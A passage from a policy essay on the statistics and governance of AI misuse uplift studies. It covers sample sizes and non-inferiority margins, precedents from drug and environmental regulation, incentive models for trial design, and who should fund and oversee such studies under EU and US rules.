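
For 95 percent power, 1.645 replaces 0.842 in the formula, and the required sample size is about 490. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so small margins quickly require impractically large samples.

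| Margin | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 120 |
| 5 points | 280 | 490 |
| 2 points | 1,740 | 3,050 |
| 1 point | 7,000 | 12,200 |

These figures are based on a 5 percent chance of clearing a model whose uplift equals the margin. At 2.5 percent, the standard in most drug trials, the numbers for a 5-point margin rise to about 355 and 590.

A study needs many more people to clear a model that helps slightly than one that doesn't help at all. If the true uplift is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the study needs about 890 people per arm for 80 percent power.

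Most uplift studies are far smaller than this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and the median sample was 110. A study with 55 people per arm and a 6 percent baseline has 80 percent power to rule out only uplifts of about 11 points or more.

### Generic drugs and diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have decades of experience with this kind of test. In the early 1970s, reports of poisoning with the heart drug digoxin showed that two products containing the same dose of a drug can deliver different amounts to the body. According to *Bioequivalence*, the FDA ended years of argument in 1992 when it settled on a rule for comparing a copy with the original. The 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their average absorption must lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent. A 90 percent interval leaves 5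 percent on each side, so the rule amounts to two one-sided tests, one for too little absorption and one for too much. *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies* notes that most regulators still use these limits.

A company can usually meet the rule with between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers, according to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*. Each volunteer takes both products in random order, which removes the effect of the differences between people that make uplift studies noisy. Uplift researchers can't easily copy this design, because someone who has learned a task with a model can't unlearn it before trying again without one.

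The FDA's rule on diabetes drugs is a closer parallel, because it concerned a rare and serious harm. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry*, traces it to a 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone, which had been on the market since 1999. The analysis estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with the drug (95 percent interval, 3 to 98 percent). Turner thought the analysis was badly done and had told the FDA's advisers so. The advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market, but the FDA still wanted better evidence about new drugs. It asked for that evidence in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance that was officially non-binding.

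The rule had two stages. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound of the 95 percent interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8, which ruled out an increase of 80 percent or more in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would very likely require a large trial afterward to show that the bound was below 1.3. The FDA would conclude that there was "no unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk" only once the company had shown this.

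The number of events determines how small an increase in risk such a trial can rule out. If a drug has no effect on risk, ruling out a ratio of 1.8 with 90 percent power requires about 120 heart attacks, strokes or deaths across both arms, and ruling out 1.3 requires about 610. The laboratory trial had nine successes. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 participants to rule out a 30 percent relative increase in a success rate of 6 percent.

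Companies ran the trials, and none found a higher risk of the heart attacks and strokes that had prompted the rule. Some found a lower risk. After one such trial of empagliflozin, the FDA approved the drug in 2016 for reducing cardiovascular deaths in some patients. The FDA also lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone. In 2018, an advisory panel voted to continue the heart trials with improvements, as *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* describes, but the FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020.

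The replacement draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets no single upper bound on risk for all drugs. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug, with minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. Companies may still have to rule out a particular degree of risk if a specific concern arises.

The rule's history shows that regulators can get large studies of this kind done, and that they can relax the requirement after repeated reassuring results. The second lesson applies less well to AI, because a new AI model is usually more capable than the one before it, while a new diabetes drug is not usually more dangerous. Past reassuring trials are therefore weaker evidence about the next model. The two-stage design is more useful. A developer could meet a loose margin before release and a strict one afterward, provided it could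 still add safeguards if the second study went badly.

### Power analysis and pollution

Environmental scientists had the same argument about industrial waste. Peterman (1990), in *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management*, reported that of the surveyed papers that had failed to reject a null hypothesis, 98 percent gave neither their power nor their miss rate, yet 52 percent drew conclusions as if there were no effect.

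Around the same time, some scientists objected that the precautionary principle had nothing to do with science, since it called for action without statistically significant evidence. Peterman and the legal scholar Michael M'Gonigle replied in a 1992 article that power analysis could give the principle a rigorous basis. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues (1994) set out a rule. If a study finds no significant harm but had less than 95 percent power to detect harm of a specified size, nobody should take a claim of harmlessness seriously. If it had at least 95 percent power, the claim deserves weight, but only for the conditions tested. A company that wanted to discharge a substance would have to test it under a wide range of conditions, with high power in each, and find no harm in any of them.

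Any study that satisfies M'Gonigle and colleagues' rule would also pass a non-inferiority test with the specified harm as its margin. In a one-sided study with an alpha of 5 percent and 95 percent power, that harm lies 3.29 standard errors above zero. A non-significant result is at most 1.645 standard errors above zero, so its upper confidence bound, another 1.645 higher, can't exceed the specified harm.

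The reverse isn't true, because power depends on a study's design, while the upper bound also depends on its results. The laboratory trial had only about 60 percent power to detect a 10-point uplift, so under the 1994 rule it couldn't support a claim that the uplift was smaller than that. Yet the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm, and the upper bound of 6.9 points excludes 10. Power is the right thing to check before a study, but the bound seems the better criterion afterward because it uses all the evidence.

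### Who says 5 points is small?

A study can't show that uplift is too small to matter if its margin is arbitrary, and researchers often don't justify theirs. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* cites three reviews of non-inferiority trials in medicine. The share of reports that justified the margin was 20 percent in 2006, 46 percent in 2010 and 46 percent in 2016.

Drug researchers have a standard method for deciding how much worse a new drug can be than an existing one. As *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* explains, they can take a cautious estimate of how much the existing drug outperforms a placebo, then require the new drug to keep a share of that benefit, typically at least half. Uplift researchers have no equivalent method, because no earlier trial shows how much uplift the public can tolerate. They have to work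 out that limit from the harm the uplift could cause.

The central estimates in Righetti's model of lone attackers give a rough margin. They imply that each extra percentage point of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work adds about 1,000 expected deaths a year, even if no more people attempt an attack. At $8.75 million per death, with six months of exposure and half of the harm avoidable, one point of uplift causes about $2.2 billion in avoidable harm. The margin is a safeguard's cost divided by that figure, and the safeguard is worth having if the uplift is larger. The margin would be 1.4 points for the $3 billion delay in the earlier example, about a tenth of a point for the $250 million filter, and a few thousandths of a point for the $5 million filter.

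By this standard, 10 points is far too generous, because Righetti assumed that same uplift in the scenario he valued at about $100 billion a year.

However, succeeding in the trial was easier than doing the real work. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. If only one in ten of the people who succeeded in the trial could do the real work, every margin would be ten times larger. The margin for the delay would be 14 points, and the trial has already ruled out an uplift that large. But the margin for the $5 million filter would still be about 0.02 points, and no affordable study could rule out an uplift that small. A non-inferiority test can therefore help a developer avoid an expensive precaution such as the delay, but on these estimates it can't justify dropping a cheap one such as the filter.

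### When a careless trial looks reassuring

In an ordinary trial, carelessness usually hides the effect researchers hope to find, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help the model pass. If people in the AI arm hardly use the model, or people in the internet arm secretly do, the arms will look alike. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. Suppose a model adds 8 points for people who use it properly, but only 60 percent of the AI arm do. The average uplift is then 4.8 points, so a large enough study would clear the model at a 5-point margin.

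A task that nobody can complete can also make uplift look too small to matter. If all 153 people in the laboratory trial had failed, the upper bound on uplift would have been 4.8 points instead of 6.9, low enough to meet the 5-point margin. The result would have looked more reassuring even though the trial had measured less of the models' effect.

The trial's records are mixed. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional use of AI, though leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. In the AI arm, some people used the models heavily and others barely at all. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the most favorable task, which is some evidence that low use didn't hide a large effect. It isn't conclusive, because people who are struggling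 may ask for more help. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner on average, so the models helped some participants.

According to *The REthinking Clinical Trials Program Retreat 2023*, researchers running non-inferiority trials usually prefer to analyze only the people who followed the study plan, because including everyone else tends to shrink the difference. But *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* found that including everyone was more cautious in practice. In the laboratory trial, the gap on the most favorable task was 13.5 points among all participants and 17.2 among those who attended regularly. The safest rule is to clear a model only if it passes both analyses.

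Researchers should also set a minimum level of model use before the trial and check the chat logs against it. They could add a task on which the model is already known to help. If the AI arm does no better than the control arm on that task, something is wrong with the trial, and its other results shouldn't reassure anyone.

### One route and one kind of user

A careful trial can show that uplift is small only for the tasks and people it covered. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers have to restrict the possible routes to misuse to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. METR makes a similar point about the laboratory trial, which directly tested only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Measuring uplift for teams of experts working on something new would require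 a different and much harder study.

A developer could test several routes and clear the model only if it passed every test. It wouldn't need a Bonferroni correction to guard against misses, because a model that is dangerous on any one route has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that route. But requiring the model to pass every test leads to more false alarms. If three independent tests each have 80 percent power, a harmless model passes all three only 51 percent of the time. With 95 percent power, it passes all three 86 percent of the time, but at a 5-point margin and a 6 percent baseline, the three tests need almost 3,000 participants in total.

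The choice of participants is harder to fix. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training. An upper bound on uplift from such a group could be accurate for beginners but too low for a determined attacker with months to practice, so a trial meant to show that uplift is too small to matter should include people who already use AI well.

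## Who should have to supply and pay for adequate studies?

Clearing a model at a 5-point margin takes hundreds of participants, and someone has to recruit them, pay them and wait for the results. The burden of power is the duty to supply a study large enough to detect the danger, and to bear the consequences if the study is too small. When a developer releases a model because a small study found no danger, the public bears those consequences.

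### What the starting assumption rewards

If a model counts as safe until a study proves uplift, a developer that wants to release it gains from running a small study. If the model counts as dangerous until cleared, a small study will probably fail to clear it, so a developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a larger one.

This second incentive works only on developers who expect to pass. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) modeled a company that knows how good its product is and chooses how many people to test. They showed that if the product falls below the regulator's standard, the company does best with the smallest trial the regulator permits, because more data makes it less likely to pass by chance.

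Uplift studies would work the same way. A model whose true uplift is one and a half times the margin would pass a non-inferiority test about 0.2 percent of the time in a study of the conventional size, 1.2 percent with a quarter as many participants, and 2.5 percent with a sixteenth as many. Even a 2.5 percent chance of skipping a very expensive precaution can be worth far more than the study costs. A regulator that reverses the starting assumption therefore needs to set a minimum study size too.

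### Making bad bets unprofitable

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, treats approval as a game between a regulator and a company. The regulator first commits to a test. The company, which knows whether its product is any good, then decides whether to pay for a trial. If it does, the regulator applies the test to the results. A company with a bad product still passes with probability alpha, so it expects to gain alpha times the benefit of approval, minus the cost of the trial. It will stay away if

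alpha < cost of the trial ÷ benefit of approval

On this view, the test is mainly meant to discourage companies from submitting bad products. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) restates the result from the side of the regulator, whose test gives the best worst-case outcome if and only if no company with a bad product can expect to profit from a trial.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example. A trial costs $10 million, an ineffective drug passes 5 percent of the time, and an effective one passes 80 percent of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval brings in $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. Companies with ineffective drugs will then run trials, and if there are 20 such drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved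 drugs will be ineffective. Lowering the pass rate for ineffective drugs (alpha) to 0.5 percent makes these trials unprofitable again.

The right error rate therefore varies with the money at stake. In his lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) divides an average cost of $119.2 million for the last stage of drug trials by an average benefit of $802 million, which gives an error rate, alpha, of 14.9 percent. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the figure is 2.7 percent. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* that, as long as companies don't lose money overall, the share of approved products that are bad is at most alpha times the benefit, divided by the cost. They conclude that the FDA could be less strict with typical drugs but isn't strict enough with those that earn $100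 billion or more.

In misuse studies, a dangerous model corresponds to the bad drug, and permission to skip a precaution to approval. Alpha is then the chance of a miss, meaning that a dangerous model is cleared. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. The table combines that figure with the invented precaution costs used earlier, on the assumption that a developer who skips a precaution saves its full cost.

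| Precaution the developer would skip | Saving | Highest miss rate that deters | Expected gain from testing a dangerous model at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $5 million | 38% | −$1.7 million |
| Filter that obstructs many users | $250 million | 0.8% | $11 million |
| Three-month delay | $3 billion | 0.06% | $148 million |

A 5 percent miss rate is low enough to deter a developer from gambling on a study to avoid a cheap filter, but far too high to deter one trying to avoid a long delay. Lowering it to 0.06 percent while keeping 80 percent power would take about 2.7 times as many participants, or roughly 750 people per arm instead of 280 at a 5-point margin.

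Repeated attempts are a bigger worry, because a developer that could rerun the trial and report only the best result would have a better than even chance of clearing a dangerous model within 14 tries, at a total cost of about $27 million. Tetenov shows that a company has no reason to keep trying if a single trial is unprofitable, but here a single trial is very profitable. Requiring developers to register every study before it starts would help more than a stricter error rate.

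The theory fits AI imperfectly. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one that reaches the last stage of trials, so a lax test could lead companies to submit many useless ones. But each AI developer has only a few leading models. If 10 percent of these are dangerous, and the test clears 5 percent of the dangerous models and 80 percent of the harmless ones, only about 0.7 percent of cleared models will be dangerous. If half are dangerous, the share rises to about 6 percent. Developers also may not know whether their own model is dangerous, and the risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation could deter them even when the test doesn't.

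Tetenov left open how a regulator should respond when companies design their own trials. Hossain and colleagues deal with the choice of sample size, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that researchers adjust as the data come in.

### What current rules require

The European Union comes closest to placing the burden on developers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026,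 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess risks including chemical and biological attacks. Signatories must run rigorous evaluations, and uplift studies are one suggested method. The glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical power, but only as examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound. The code sets no figure for power, error rates or the size of effect that a study should be able to detect.

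A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. This margin allows for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and is separate from the largest acceptable uplift. An inconclusive study should therefore count against release. A developer with the laboratory trial's result, which was compatible with a gain of up to 6.9 percentage points, would need to explain why a gain that large is acceptable or what other evidence rules it out. However, each developer decides what risk is acceptable and how wide the safety margin should be, so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same result.

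The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The laboratory trial took months to prepare and eight weeks to run. A developer could therefore meet the suggested timetable without running a study that large.

California's SB 53 places a lighter duty on developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and reports on their models. These reports summarize the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their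 internal use of the models. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer that gets an unclear result must disclose its assessment but can still release the model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither state's law sets an error rate or a minimum study size.

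Official guidance doesn't fill the gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government bodies that evaluate AI, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests but not uplift studies or the interpretation of results. It refers readers to RAND for uplift studies. It says that the two errors can matter differently, but its example is a company choosing between overlooking strong job candidates and interviewing weak ones.

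### What a developer should have to disclose

Rules based on disclosure work only if readers can tell what a study could detect. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Among other things, developers should state which scores would rule a danger in or out, when they chose those thresholds, and how uncertain the results are.

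The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies. It asks developers to be clear about what a study "does and doesn't have sufficient power to show", and not to overstate the findings of small ones. It also asks them to describe how they recruited people, how much AI experience and training those people had, whether safeguards were on, and how they stopped the comparison group from using AI. This is good advice, but a developer could follow all of it and still run a study with ten people, because STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are.

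Even for benchmarks, developers have disclosed different information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models tested on versions of the same virology benchmark. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison. The reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

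A standard for uplift studies could also require each study to report the smallest uplift it had a 95 percent chance of detecting. For the laboratory trial's main outcome, a rough calculation puts this at about 18 percentage points above the internet arm's success rate. Reporting that figure beside "no significant difference" would show readers how little the result ruled out.

### The price of a large study

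The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, according to METR. It cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. METR says the main obstacle to running more trials is a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operations, and that money is less of a barrier.

METR also notes that most of the costs stay the same when another AI model is added once the participants are in place. Adding participants is more expensive. The trial cost about $12,400 per person on average. If half of its budget was fixed and the rest grew with the number of participants, a study with 280 people per arm would cost about $4.4 million. If the whole budget grew with the number of participants, the same study would cost about $7 million. A study with a 2-point margin would need about 3,500 people in total and cost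 between $23 million and $43 million.

Whether that is expensive depends on the precaution. With a 10 percent chance of danger, a study whose only use is to avoid an unnecessary precaution is worth at most $4.5 million for the $5 million filter and $2.7 billion for the three-month delay. A developer therefore shouldn't pay $7 million for a study to avoid the filter, but should pay that much for one that might avoid the delay.

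Participants may also learn dangerous skills. On Righetti's central estimates, each additional graduate who can do the real laboratory work adds about 0.005 expected deaths a year, or about $43,000 in annual harm at $8.75 million per life. That is more than three times the average cost of a participant in the laboratory trial. A study that taught 560 people these skills would add nearly three expected deaths a year. So if a study does teach dangerous skills, the hazard can limit its size before the budget does.

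The usual solution is to have participants work on harmless substitutes. If they then gain only 1 percent of the dangerous skill, the expected harm falls to about $430 per person per year, a minor addition to the budget. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that a harmless substitute may not reproduce the real task well. Recruiting only people with security clearances would also reduce the hazard, but they may know much more than a typical attacker. Large samples therefore suit studies of basic skills, where substitutes work well. Studies of experts on sensitive problems will probably have to stay small, and their results will more often leave the precautionary default in place.

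### Developers, a shared fund or governments

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay for studies of its own models, as drug companies do for their drugs. This seems fair because the developer profits from the release. In Tetenov's theory, the cost of a trial also discourages companies that expect to fail. If someone else paid, a developer with a dangerous model would lose nothing by seeking clearance.

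But a developer that pays for a study usually also controls it. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. A developer can also get a reassuring result without hiding anything, by choosing a short task, inexperienced users or a small sample.

METR suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Testing three models separately at a 5-point margin would take 1,680 people, but a pooled trial in which the three AI groups shared one internet-only group would take only 1,120. At the laboratory trial's average cost, this would save about $7 million, and it would expose fewer people to sensitive material. A permanent team could also keep its skilled staff between trials. METR also raises the possibility of a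 continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

But the members of a pool would all benefit from reassuring results, so they shouldn't choose the margin or the sample size. A developer that stayed out would also learn from the published results without paying, unless the law required it to contribute.

Government institutes have less to gain than AI companies from a reassuring result, and they are better placed to run studies that involve classified information or expert teams. But their budgets depend on politicians, and taxpayers would be paying for evidence that lets private companies avoid precautions. Public money is easier to justify for work that benefits everyone, such as measuring how often novices succeed without AI, because every later study can use the result.

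The best arrangement is probably a compulsory fund. Developers would pay for the studies, an independent team would run them, and a regulator would set the margin and the minimum power. The fund would weaken the deterrent in Tetenov's theory, because submitting one more model would cost its developer little. With so few leading models, a weaker deterrent seems acceptable in exchange for studies that developers can't shrink, and a fee for each model would restore part of it.

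Independent evaluators can help under any of these arrangements. The EU code requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable or nobody suitable is available. In the second case, the developer has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The code also limits how long a developer can delay the findings of evaluators who study a model after its release, normally to 30 business days. SecureBio has done several pre-release assessments and publishes some of its own reports on them.

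Unlike outsiders, evaluators who work inside a company can confirm that participants used the model the company plans to release, that its safeguards were off, and that nobody hid an earlier trial with a worse result. These checks would prevent the 14-tries problem, but they wouldn't fix a small sample, since an honest study of 20 people still misses most effects. Evaluators therefore also need the right to call a study too small to support a release, and to publish that opinion.

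### The case against putting the burden on developers

No study can prove that a model carries zero risk, so a regulator that demanded such proof would in effect ban the model. The regulator could instead require evidence that uplift is below a stated margin, which is feasible when the precaution is burdensome. No affordable study could justify dropping a filter that imposes little burden, so the filter would in practice become permanent. That is acceptable if the burden really is small, but developers would need a way to show that the filter obstructs more legitimate work than expected.

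Large studies also favor large companies. A developer with an 80 percent chance of clearing a harmless model would pay $7 million for a study only if clearance were worth about $9 million or more. Hossain and colleagues count it as the regulator's error when a company never submits a good product. They point to drugs for rare diseases, which may earn too little to cover the cost of a trial. A small company's harmless biology model could also earn too little to cover the cost of a study.

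The EU code offers smaller companies some relief, including less detailed reports and possible support from the EU's AI Office. It also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher on benchmarks than a reference model whose risks were acceptable, and if no other difference makes it riskier. This sensibly spares models that add no new danger, but the developer needs to know the reference model in detail, and a small company rarely knows a competitor's model that well. Regulators could solve this by publishing benchmark scores below which no large study is necessary. It would also help to require developers to pay into a fund for studies, with fees based on revenue.

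The third complaint is that large trials delay release. METR notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a large trial takes months. At the invented value of $1 billion a month, even an eight-week wait would cost about $2 billion. Developers can avoid most of this delay by releasing the model with safeguards and running the study afterward. They would then need an adequate study to remove the safeguards, and an inconclusive one would leave them on. Most users would have the model on the first day, and the developer would still have a reason to pay for a good study if the safeguards were costly.

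That solution doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The developer has to meet the burden before release or keep the model back. An open model that matches a closed one on benchmarks may still be less safe, because the closed model may have filters that the open one can't enforce. Public funding makes the most sense for open-weight models, since many of their developers earn little from each release, while researchers and small businesses may benefit a great deal. A government institute could test the most capable ones before release, at a miss rate well below 5 percent because nobody could withdraw the model afterward. Developers of weaker ones could rely on the published benchmark limits, as long as regulators set those limits for models without safeguards.
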